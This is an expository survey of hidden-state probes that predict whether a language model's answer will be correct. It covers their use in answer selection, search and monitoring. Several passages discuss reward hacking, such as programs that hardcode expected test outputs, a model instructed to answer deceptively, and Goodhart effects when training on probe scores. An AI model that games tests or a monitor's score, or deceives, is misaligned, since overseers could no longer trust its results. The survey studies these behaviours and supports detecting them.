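# Using internal success probes as lightweight critics and monitors for language models

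## What a success probe is and where its score can be used

A success probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while working on a question to estimate whether the model's answer will be correct or earn a high reward. Researchers mostly build such probes for questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, logic and programming. In ordinary use the check is often missing, because a user who asks for a proof has no answer key and a thorough test suite takes a lot of work to write. The probe's score can substitute for the check and takes little computation. Engineers can use it to choose among several answers, to decide when a model should stop working, to supply a signal during training, or to watch for a model that passes its tests without doing the intended task.

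### Hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's list determines the probabilities of the next token. Since each layer also uses the hidden states of earlier tokens, the list at the final token of a prompt carries information about the whole prompt. For each question, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 29 lists of 2,048 numbers, almost 60,000 in all, from the last prompt token alone. None of these numbers is labeled "correct", so the probe combines them in a weighted sum that separates success from failure.

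Four more terms come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from scores on its outputs. The *policy* is the language model being sampled or trained. A *rollout* is one complete sampled response, including any reasoning before the answer. A *verifier* is an external check of whether a response is correct, such as a test suite or an answer key. The *reward* is the number assigned to a rollout during training, often 1 if it passes the verifier and 0 if not.

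### Building a probe

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) follows the recipe in nearly its simplest form. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote one program for each of 444 programming tasks. Each task's unit tests served as the verifier, and 40.1% of the programs passed. For every task, Di Cicco saved the hidden state at the last prompt token, a list of 2,560 numbers per layer, and paired it with the label "pass" or "fail".

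The probe is then a logistic regression on those pairs:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number used as an offset, and p is the predicted probability of success. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid then maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

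In a toy example, the hidden state h has two numbers, the probe's weights are w = (0.8, 0.5), and its offset is b = −0.3. A rollout with h = (2.0, −1.0) gets 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, so p = 0.69. Another with h = (0.5, −2.0) gets 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −0.9, so p = 0.29. If the verifier fails the second rollout, its label y is 0. Training then shifts the weights in proportion to (y − p)h, which here is −0.29 times (0.5, −2.0), and the offset in proportion to (y − p). With a step size of 0.1, the weights become roughly (0.79, 0.56) and the offset −0.33, and the prediction for that rollout drops from 0.29 to 0.26. Training consists only of repeating this update over all the labeled rollouts, while the language model stays frozen.

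With 2,560 weights and only a few hundred tasks, a probe can easily memorize its training data. Di Cicco therefore compresses the hidden states to the directions along which they vary most, penalizes large weights, and scores the probe on held-out tasks, averaging over 50 random splits. Di Cicco also chooses the layer using only the training portion of each split, since picking the layer with the best test score would inflate that score.

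When a question contributes several rollouts, the data must be split by question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that earlier work on the same model used a random split that put rows built from the same source item on both sides, which inflated the results.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, allowed a slightly larger probe with a hidden layer between the input and the prediction, but their search over settings often selected a purely linear one. They also reweighted the training loss, because most of a strong model's answers are correct and a probe can look accurate by always predicting success.

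### Where to read and what to predict

A probe can read a model's hidden state before the answer, during the reasoning, or after the answer. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee et al., 2026) uses the first and last of these positions. Its prefill state is the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, and its answer state is the hidden state at the last token of the finished answer. A score from the prefill state can save the computation of an attempt that is likely to fail, but it can't favor one rollout over another, because all rollouts from a prompt share that state. A score from the answer state can compare rollouts, but only after the model has generated them.

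Zhang and colleagues applied probes partway through a model's reasoning. They split long reasoning traces into chunks wherever words like "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new approach, had a second language model extract and grade the intermediate answer in each chunk, and read the hidden state at the chunk's last token. For one 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, they also read earlier positions within a chunk. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, so a good part of the signal is present well before the model states the answer.

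The probe's prediction target is a separate choice. In the examples so far, the target is the correctness of one particular answer. Another possible target is the expected reward on a prompt, which is the average reward over many rollouts. The two are easy to confuse at the last prompt token, where a label from a single rollout is a noisy sample of that average. Expected reward also differs from difficulty as people see it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares linear probes for both on the same pre-answer hidden states and finds a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

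A probe can also target *reward hacking*, which is getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) includes such a probe as a side experiment. The probe is trained to distinguish correct programs from programs that hardcode the expected outputs, which pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. A correctness probe trained only on the visible tests would learn to score both kinds of program highly.

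A probe that detects mistakes in a model's reasoning can be useless for predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes on three small models detect an error planted in the reasoning almost perfectly, but at the same layers, they predict whether that error will spoil the final answer no better than chance.

### Measuring a probe

The usual measure of a probe is *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Di Cicco's probe reaches 0.881 on held-out tasks.

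AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the answers that score 0.7 should be correct. It is commonly summarized by expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the actual success rate in each. Halving a calibrated probe's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes it badly calibrated, and something similar happens in practice when a probe is applied to new material. One of Zhang and colleagues' probes, trained on logic puzzles and tested on hard competition mathematics, ranked answers about as well as a probe trained on that mathematics (0.81), but its calibration error was 0.31, against 0.10 for the probe trained on mathematics. A fixed threshold such as "stop at 0.9" would have been unreliable there.

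A probe that merely recognizes hard questions can do well on both measures. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. One question has nine correct responses out of ten, and every response to it scores 1. Another has one correct response out of ten, and every response scores 0. Of the 100 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, 81 are in the right order, 18 are ties and one is reversed, which gives an AUROC of 0.9. Within either question all the scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help choose between responses.

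The remedy is a *within-question comparison*, which sets correct and incorrect answers to the same question against each other. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC,

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same question. In the example above λ is 0.18. With only one rollout per question λ is zero, and the pooled figure contains no within-question evidence at all. Di Cicco's 0.881 is of this type. Prompt length alone gives 0.657, and the probe keeps 0.842 after Di Cicco subtracts the linear effect of length from the hidden states, but length is only one of the *surface features* (properties measurable without hidden states) that go with difficulty.

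Bulut then measures how well problem difficulty alone predicts success. On 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of a problem's other attempts predicts the outcome of a given attempt with an AUROC of 0.873. This predictor uses no information from the attempt itself, yet its score falls within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in published work on hidden-state probes. Bulut also rebuilt one such probe, which reads a smaller model after only four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

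That result concerns very early readings of one model on mathematics, and Kirin's evidence is more favorable. Kirin probed the first 48 tokens of reasoning on synthetic logic questions, keeping only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. Across questions, a baseline built from token confidence and simple facts about the question did as well as the hidden states. But given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe ranked the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple word-based classifier reading the same 48 tokens did about as well, and on a sibling model the probe's figure was 57%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. So probes can sometimes pick up something about the particular attempt, but a high AUROC pooled across questions is poor evidence that they do.

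The score only needs to separate easy questions from hard ones when it is used to decide which questions to send to a bigger model, but choosing the best of ten answers to one question requires a score that separates better answers to that question from worse ones.

### Origins and cost

Researchers have been concerned about question difficulty since the method began. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained a model to predict the fraction it would get right. They noted that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, and when they compared two models with different training data, they found only a small effect specific to each model. They also fine-tuned the entire network rather than training a probe on a frozen model. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's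 Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small network on a frozen model's hidden states to label statements true or false. It reached 71% to 83% average accuracy on topics absent from its training data, but did worse on sentences the model had written itself. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that this classifier failed on negated statements, having learned only from affirmative ones. Later work moved from predicting whether statements are true to predicting whether a model's own answers succeed.

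Azaria and Mitchell pointed out that such a classifier can run alongside the model's output. The model already computes the hidden states to produce its next token. Alkiek and colleagues report that a linear probe adds one dot product, with no measurable delay and no second model. For Di Cicco's model, that means 2,560 multiplications, compared with the billions the network performs for every token. Sampling and verifying enough rollouts to train the probe takes much more work, and moving the probe to a new domain means sampling and verifying more. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model usually lack.

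### Decodable does not mean used

A probe shows that information about success can be extracted from the hidden states, but not whether the model uses that information to produce its answer. To test that, researchers have to intervene by changing the hidden state and checking whether the answer changes.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on number puzzles, then used probes on its hidden states to predict whether its answers were correct. By the end of a solution, the probes did this with an AUROC of about 0.94. If the model used the direction the probes found, pushing its hidden states toward "correct" should have improved its answers. In one test on 256 problems, the push fixed three answers and broke seven, and no variant they tried gave a consistent gain. The model is tiny and the task artificial,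 so larger systems may behave differently.

Tiwari and colleagues found a partial separation between the features a truth probe relies on and those that affect the model's answer. They instructed a 9-billion-parameter model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then split its hidden states into thousands of component features. They ranked these features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, but changed the probe's score the most.

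None of this is a problem for someone who only wants a forecast. Kirin compares the probe to a fuel gauge, which is informative about the trip even though pushing the needle does not fill the tank. Problems start when something acts to raise the probe's score directly.

### Reading, selecting and training

The amount of optimization pressure on the score depends on how people use it. If they only log it or show it to a user, the policy produces the same rollouts it would have produced without the probe, and the probe makes mistakes about as often as it did in testing, provided the questions are similar to the test questions.

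Errors in the score are more likely to matter when it is used to select rollouts. Suppose one rollout in fifty is wrong but gets a near-perfect score. A person who reads one rollout will rarely see such a case. A program that samples 64 independent rollouts and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 73% chance of having at least one in its pool, and the near-perfect score makes that rollout more likely to be kept.

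Training on the probe's score makes high-scoring rollouts more likely and also changes the network whose hidden states the probe reads. The policy can then move toward responses or internal states that were absent from the probe's training data. This risk is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimize it.

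## Choosing the best of several finished answers

The most direct way to act on a probe's score is best-of-n selection. The policy samples n answers y₁, …, yₙ to the same question, the probe gives each answer a score s(yᵢ), and the rule returns the answer with the highest score. This leaves both the policy and the probe unchanged. Sampling n answers takes about n times as much compute as sampling one, but scoring them adds very little.

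Choosing among finished answers can't produce a correct answer if the model never wrote one. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures this limit for a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. The model solves 20.9% of the problems on a single try. With 32 samples per problem, at least one is correct for 77.2% of the problems, which is the accuracy a perfect verifier reaches. Accuracy falls to 53.1% if the verifier is wrong 10% of the time, and to 28.7% if it is wrong 30% of the time.

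The drop is steep because of the hard problems. Suppose one in twenty samples for a hard problem is correct and the verifier errs 10% of the time. Correct answers that it approves then make up 4.5% of all samples, and wrong answers that it approves make up 9.5%, so an approved answer is correct only about a third of the time. A verifier that checks only the format of an answer reaches 21.3%, no better than picking at random. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier, reaches 45.5%.

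### From AUROC to correct picks

When the pool contains one correct and one incorrect answer, selection succeeds if the correct answer scores higher, or if the two scores tie and a coin flip picks the correct one. The probability of success equals the within-question AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.74 means that selection succeeds for 74% of such pairs.

In larger pools, the AUROC no longer determines the result. Suppose a pool has one correct answer and seven incorrect ones, and the correct answer's score is distributed like the highest of three incorrect answers' scores. It then beats a single incorrect answer three times out of four, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. It beats all seven only three times out of ten, because it counts as three of ten draws that are each equally likely to be the highest. Suppose instead that half of correct answers outscore every incorrect answer, while the other half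 score just like incorrect ones. The AUROC is again 0.75, but selection succeeds 56% of the time. Best-of-n depends on the top of the ranking, so a few wrong answers with extremely high scores reduce its accuracy more than the AUROC suggests.

### SWIFT

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIFT, a linear scorer for choosing the best of several finished answers. It uses the hidden states of every token in an answer, at every layer.

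At token t, SWIFT joins the hidden states of all layers into one long list, h_t. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this list combines 32 layers and the input embedding, each with 4,096 numbers, for a total of 135,168. Two weighted sums of the list give the token a reward and a gate:

r_t = w_r·h_t + b_r

g_t = sigmoid(w_g·h_t + b_g)

The reward can be any number, positive or negative. The gate lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the token counts. The score of the whole answer is the gated average

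R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t,

where both sums run over the answer's tokens and a tiny minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose that an answer has three tokens with rewards 0.5, −1 and 3, and gates 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Then R = (0.05 − 0.1 + 2.4) / 1 = 2.35, while the plain average of the rewards is only 0.83. The gate allows a few informative tokens to determine the score of a long answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, removing it lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 54.8%, averaged over three policies and three pool sizes.

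The training signal is the correctness of the final answer, y = 1 or y = 0, and the loss is the usual one for a binary classifier:

L = −[y log sigmoid(R) + (1 − y) log(1 − sigmoid(R))].

For R = 2.35, the predicted probability of success is 0.91. The loss is 0.09 if the answer is correct and 2.44 if it is wrong. No label marks which token contains the mistake, so the gate has to learn only from whether the final answer is correct.

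SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, made up of two lists of 135,168 weights and two offsets. Guo and colleagues compared it with six open reward models, which are separate language models that read an answer's text and score it. These have 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on between 160,000 and 1.5 million answers. SWIFT's training data for each dataset was 48,000 answers, eight to each of 6,000 questions. The table shows accuracy on 500 test questions per dataset, with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy.

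| Dataset | One sample | SWIFT, best of 64 | Best rival, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 47.2% | 62.6% | 53.4% (Skywork) |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 80.4% | 90.6% | 91.0% (fine-tuned Eurus) |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 79.2% (Skywork) |
| Imbue Code Comprehension | 47.6% | 85.0% | 76.0% (fine-tuned Eurus) |

SWIFT's lead on MATH is 46 questions out of 500, far more than chance would explain. Results on GSM8K are close. With Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuned Eurus model beats SWIFT at best-of-16 (91.2% against 89.6%) and leads by two questions at best-of-64. With Ministral-8B as the policy, the reward model RLHFlow ties with SWIFT at 93.4% for best-of-64. More samples do not always help. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, SWIFT's accuracy falls from 54.6% at 16 samples to 53.6% at 64.

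The baselines date from 2023 and 2024, and Skywork led the reward models of its size in October 2024. SWIFT also had an advantage over six of the seven baselines because Guo and colleagues trained it separately for each policy and dataset, on that policy's own answers to similar questions. The seventh is a copy of Eurus, one of the six, that they trained further on the same answers. It reaches only 50.2% at best-of-64 on MATH, but they trained it through a very small adapter, so more thorough fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap with SWIFT.

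A version of SWIFT that uses the model's output scores for the next token and no hidden states reaches 55.8% on MATH at best-of-64. This is higher than every competing method listed but 6.8 points below the full version, so the hidden states of the earlier layers seem to help, at least compared with this one alternative.

It is less clear what SWIFT responds to. In the scored examples that Guo and colleagues print, the largest contributions come from numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends the model's turn. The end marker in one wrong answer has a gated reward of −73. The state at the end of an answer may well summarize how the reasoning went. But a rollout that hits the 1,024-token limit has no end marker and often no boxed answer, and it usually counts as wrong, so a selector could gain a lot just by avoiding unfinished answers. Guo and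 colleagues tested neither a selector limited to such surface features nor a majority vote, so we can't tell from their results whether SWIFT assesses the reasoning or just avoids unfinished answers.

### Surface features as a control

Kirin ran this control on a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers four times. The model answered each synthetic logic question four times, and on 39 held-out questions it gave both correct and incorrect answers. For these questions, a probe on the hidden states of the complete answers picked a correct answer 34 times. Random choice would be right 23.0 times on average, so this looks like strong evidence for the probe.

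A second selector used no hidden states, only the answer's length, a length ratio, whether the answer contained a final-answer line and whether it had hit the token limit. It picked correctly 35 times because 34 of the 39 groups contained an answer from which the grading program could extract no final choice, and in 26 groups avoiding such answers guaranteed a correct pick.

Kirin then removed the shortcut by resampling until every question had four answers with a readable final choice, without checking whether the answers were correct. Of 110 held-out questions, 32 had a mix of correct and incorrect answers. The probe still beat chance on these, picking a correct answer for 27 where chance would give 20.7, but the surface selector did so for 24. The 95% interval for the probe's three-question lead runs from 6 percentage points behind to 25 ahead, so it is unclear whether the hidden states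 add anything.

The hidden states were more clearly useful for abstention, where the model declines to answer if the score is low. Kirin ranked 614 held-out answers to the logic questions by their scores and accepted the top 70%. With surface features alone, 88.4% of the accepted answers were correct, and adding the hidden states raised this to 92.6%. Abstention compares answers to different questions, so a probe can legitimately do better by recognizing hard questions. The probe in this test also read each answer up to the final-answer line. An audit found that 56% of the answers in a large part of the data had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe was partly checking a written answer rather than predicting one.

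Kirin's earlier probe, which reads only the first 48 tokens of reasoning on the logic questions, did not improve abstention decisions once all four answers were finished. It was added to a baseline that already used the answers' agreement, length and token confidence, along with facts about the question. The probe did carry some information beyond agreement, since it still separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.69 when all the readable answers matched. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so there was little room for improvement.

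A larger test on mathematics gives hidden states a small advantage over surface features. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, take the final-layer hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and pass the sequence to a small network with about 2 million parameters. Their loss compares answers to the same question. For a correct answer i and an incorrect answer j, it is

log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))),

averaged over all such pairs. Adding the same amount to every score for a question leaves this loss unchanged, so the network gains nothing by recognizing that a question is easy. On GSM8K, switching from the ordinary classifier loss to this one raised the within-question AUROC from 0.687 to 0.718 and best-of-8 accuracy from 83.9% to 85.9%. The benefit is not universal. On a set of harder problems the gain in accuracy was within the variation between training runs, and Guo and colleagues found a pairwise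 loss slightly worse for SWIFT, at 57.0% against 57.5%.

Li and Zhu also tried simple scores such as the total log-probability of the answer, the average uncertainty per token, and length. For each of 16 combinations of policy and dataset, they compared HSRM with whichever simple score did best. HSRM won 12 times, tied twice and lost twice, leading by 0.6 points on average and 2.4 at most. This comparison favors the simple scores, because nobody would know in advance which one to use. Total log-probability was the best of them in seven cases, and choosing the shortest answer was best in three. Still, simple scores that any sampling program can record achieve most of what HSRM achieves in these tests.

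Another alternative that takes little compute is a model that reads the solution's text instead of the hidden states. In Li and Zhu's tests, a small network of this kind performed at chance within questions, with an AUROC of 0.519. However, they trained it from scratch on answers to 500 problems, which is very little text for learning to judge mathematics. Kirin instead fine-tuned a pretrained language model to read the first 48 tokens of reasoning on the logic questions. That model ranked held-out pairs about as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.74. The hidden states may mainly offer a convenient way to get information that is also in the text.

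### Comparisons with newer reward models

The strongest model compared with HSRM is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from 2025, which scores each step of a solution rather than only the finished answer. HSRM nearly matches it on GSM8K while using about 100,000 times fewer operations per answer. The larger model does better on harder mathematics, most clearly on problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. This result is less favorable than SWIFT's wins over older reward models, and is probably a better guide to how a small scorer compares with a specialized model.

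*Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) also compares hidden-state scores with a process reward model, on contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions. A two-layer network scores 64 reasoning traces from their hidden states, and each trace's vote is weighted by its score. The paper reports that this beat weighting by the process reward model for every combination of policy and benchmark, by up to 4.2 points. The contests are short, though, and with 30 problems and four runs, 4.2 points would be five answers out of 120.

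The difference in method may matter as much as the difference in scorer. Li and Zhu return a single top-scoring answer, while *Hidden States as Early Signals* adds up the scores of all traces that reach the same final answer. In symbols, each candidate answer a gets the total

V(a) = Σ s(yᵢ), summed over the rollouts yᵢ whose final answer is a,

and the answer with the largest total wins. Suppose that three rollouts end in 12, with scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and two end in 15, with scores 0.9 and 0.3. Best-of-n returns 15 because of the single score of 0.9. The weighted vote returns 12, by 1.6 to 1.2.

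A weighted vote is much less sensitive to one inflated score than picking the top-scoring answer. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), which tests a lightweight verifier on 128 traces per question, picking the top-scoring trace is on average more than 10 points less accurate than the weighted vote. With very few samples, the scores mainly help by settling disagreements. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), a plain majority vote over two samples gives 70.0% on a set of competition problems, slightly below the 71.0% from a single answer generated by taking the model's most likely token at each step. Weighting the two-sample vote by a small verifier's scores gives 72.7%.

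### Majority vote as a control

A reranker that beats random choice may still do no better than majority voting, which returns the most common answer. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this with a linear probe on factual questions in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. For Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.948 on trivia questions. Yet returning the highest-scoring answer raised accuracy only from 72.9% to 77.2%, about the same as majority voting. The results were similar with larger pools of 32 samples and across two policies and four sets of questions. Both methods remained far below the accuracy possible if a correct answer were chosen whenever the samples included one.

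When Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for a second model, no better than a score based on how often each answer occurs. The probe had mostly learned which questions the model can answer, so they used it to estimate confidence and not to choose answers.

A verifier and a majority vote can have similar overall accuracy but succeed on different questions. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows this for a trained verifier that is not a hidden-state probe, using pools of 32 answers to GSM8K problems that include both correct and incorrect ones. The verifier picks a correct answer on 76.5% of all these problems, and majority voting does so on 75.4%. When most of the samples are correct, voting is right 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. When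 correct answers are in the minority, voting is right 19.3% of the time, slightly less often than a random pick, while the verifier's accuracy is about 38%, as inferred from its overall result. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the error rate is 24.7% with voting and 3.1% with the same kind of verifier.

A probe is most valuable on questions where the policy is usually wrong but sometimes right. An average over all questions can hide this, since many pools of sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, and selection can't change the result there. In Li and Zhu's tests on a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, having the probe read only the final written solution instead of the whole reasoning trace raised the within-question AUROC from 0.672 to 0.884, but best-of-8 accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 87.0%. A useful report of a reranker gives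 its accuracy on pools that contain both correct and incorrect answers, along with the accuracy of random choice and of a vote over the same samples.

Voting requires final answers that software can match. Two correct proofs or two working programs rarely have the same text, so such tasks may require choosing by score alone. Nearly all the experiments above use questions with short answers, partly because those are easy to grade, so they provide little evidence about probes on tasks where voting is least useful as an alternative.

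### New domains

Testing a probe on new questions shows whether it has learned something more general than the patterns of one dataset. Li and Zhu trained HSRM on GSM8K alone and applied it to OlympiadBench, a set of much harder mathematics problems. It performed close to the 7-billion-parameter process reward model and better than a text-only scorer with 55 million parameters. All of them remained far below the ceiling, which means that many pools held a correct solution that no scorer picked. The experiment shows transfer only from one kind of mathematics to another.

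Xi and colleagues tested a larger shift, from trivia to competition mathematics, and found that the probe's ranking of answers carried over but its probabilities did not. This would not affect plain best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. A weighted vote adds the scores, so distorted probabilities can change which answer wins.

Kirin found that probes failed more sharply when the source of the answers changed. On candidate answers from public datasets, many of them deliberately corrupted versions of correct answers, its probes chose a best candidate in up to 64% of held-out groups, where chance is 28%. On answers the model had sampled itself, the same kind of probe had an AUROC between 0.35 and 0.48, at or below chance. The test covered only 16 questions, but the result is plausible because an error inserted into a solution need not resemble one the model makes while reasoning.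 Training on the policy's own rollouts, as in SWIFT and HSRM, avoids this mismatch but requires new samples and labels for every policy.

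## Guiding generation before the answer is finished

Choosing among finished answers fails when none of them is correct. Scoring unfinished text can help in such cases because the score influences what the model writes next. The model writes several versions of the next step, and the probe scores the hidden state at the end of each. The program keeps the highest-scoring version and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *Beam search* keeps several partial answers at once. If it keeps b partial answers and the model continues each in e ways, the probe scores b × e candidates per round and the search keeps the b candidates with the highest scores.

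Suppose a solution takes five steps and the policy gets each step right half the time. About 3% of its complete answers are correct, so four answers include a correct one about 12% of the time. If the policy instead writes four versions of each step, and a perfect scorer always picks a correct version when one exists, 72% of the final answers are correct. Both methods generate about the same amount of text.

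### How a scoring error loses a good path

Real scores contain errors, and an early error can seriously harm a search. In the search tree below, the policy starts with step A or step B with equal probability, and each step has two equally likely continuations. The chance of success is the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer from a given point.

| Path | Chance of success | Probe score |
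|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A, then A1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| A, then A2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B, then B1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B, then B2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The probe overrates B, so a search that keeps only one path continues from B, picks B1 and succeeds 40% of the time. The probe would have given A1 a high score, but the policy never writes A1 because the search has dropped A. Ordinary sampling without the probe would succeed 45% of the time, so one bad comparison makes this search worse than using no probe. A search that keeps two paths continues from both A and B, finds A1 in the second round and succeeds 90% of the time.

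Ranking finished answers, as SWIFT does, also tolerates probe errors better, because an answer that begins with A stays in the pool until the end, when the probe has more evidence. Mistakes in discarding paths accumulate over a long search. If each of ten rounds independently keeps a good path with probability 95%, the path remains after all ten only about 60% of the time.

Keeping several paths requires more of the score. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that beam search has to compare entirely different lines of reasoning, such as A1 and B1, as well as continuations of the same text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives examples in which beam search does badly even with exact estimates of expected reward. This can happen when rewards are graded. If the reward for a program is the fraction of tests it passes, one opening might always lead to 0.6, while another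 leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. The second opening has the lower average, so the search drops it along with the only perfect programs.

### What the score should predict

The natural target for a partial answer is its *continuation value*, the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from there. Researchers can estimate it by sampling continuations. If six of eight succeed, the estimate is 0.75. Doing this at every step of every training example takes a lot of computation. Labeling every step with the outcome of the whole rollout takes less, but it counts good early steps in a failed solution as failures.

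Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested a probe trained with the labels that are easier to obtain on hard mathematics problems. They used repeated continuations to find wrong solutions that had been recoverable up to a particular step, after which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the probe's score at the end of the solution gave 81% of these wrong solutions at least a 50% chance of being correct. No single probe they tested, including one trained for the purpose, located the point where success became unlikely better than a rule based only on the solution's length.

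Search only has to rank the available continuations, so it doesn't need to locate the fatal step. But it does rely on the score falling soon after a bad step, and the evidence for that is mixed. Subhnil and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model's scores were lower at the fatal step than at other steps in similar positions. They detected no such difference for a 4-billion-parameter model, but they had about a tenth as many cases for it.

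A probe can also guide search toward something other than correctness. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) steers a beam search with a logistic regression trained on 1,000 pairs of responses, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. A high score means the hidden states resemble those of step-by-step reasoning, so a wrong solution can also score high.

### Temporal-difference error and the "reward subsystem"

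In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) built probes for both the continuation value and its changes. They report that a small share of the numbers in a hidden state is enough for each prediction. They call the numbers that predict value "value neurons" and those that predict changes in value "dopamine neurons". The names are an analogy with the brain, where dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward. Xu and colleagues do not claim a biological correspondence.

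The change they measure is the *temporal-difference error*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the text so far, s′ is the text after the next step, V is the estimated value, and r is the reward received at that step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less, but Xu and colleagues set it to 0.99999, so it has almost no effect. Rewards arrive only at the end, so r is 0 before then. If a paragraph raises the estimated chance of success from 0.40 to 0.75, δ is about 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. If the next paragraph contains a mistake that lowers the estimate to 0.25, δ is about −0.50. No text follows the finished answer, so if the answer is wrong, the reward and the next value are both 0, and the last δ is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

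To find the value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that reads the hidden states of one layer, to minimize squared errors over whole rollouts. This pulls each prediction toward the next one and the last prediction toward the actual reward. For each number in the hidden state, they then summed the absolute weights connecting it to the probe's hidden layer, and removed the numbers with the smallest sums. Even with 99% of the inputs removed, the probe's AUROC at the last prompt token hardly changed. The remaining numbers are the value neurons. They are sufficient for the probe's predictions, but the removed numbers may well carry the same information.

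The predictions are only modestly accurate at that position. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, against 0.60 for a linear probe on the full hidden state and 0.62 for question length. Xu and colleagues chose the amount of deletion that worked best for their own method, which favors it in this comparison, yet question length still predicted better than the value neurons for one model on both benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

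For the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues divided solutions into paragraphs and estimated the value at each boundary by sampling continuations. They trained a second probe to predict the change in value, δ, from the paragraph's average hidden state, then deleted inputs in the same way. They trained and tested it only on paragraphs that changed the estimated value by more than 0.3. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes averaged 0.28 across layers. With a cutoff of 0.1, which admits many smaller changes, it was 0.15. In the examples they plot, one neuron in the fifth layer peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes an error, but the average correlations suggest a much noisier signal.

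### Does the model depend on these neurons?

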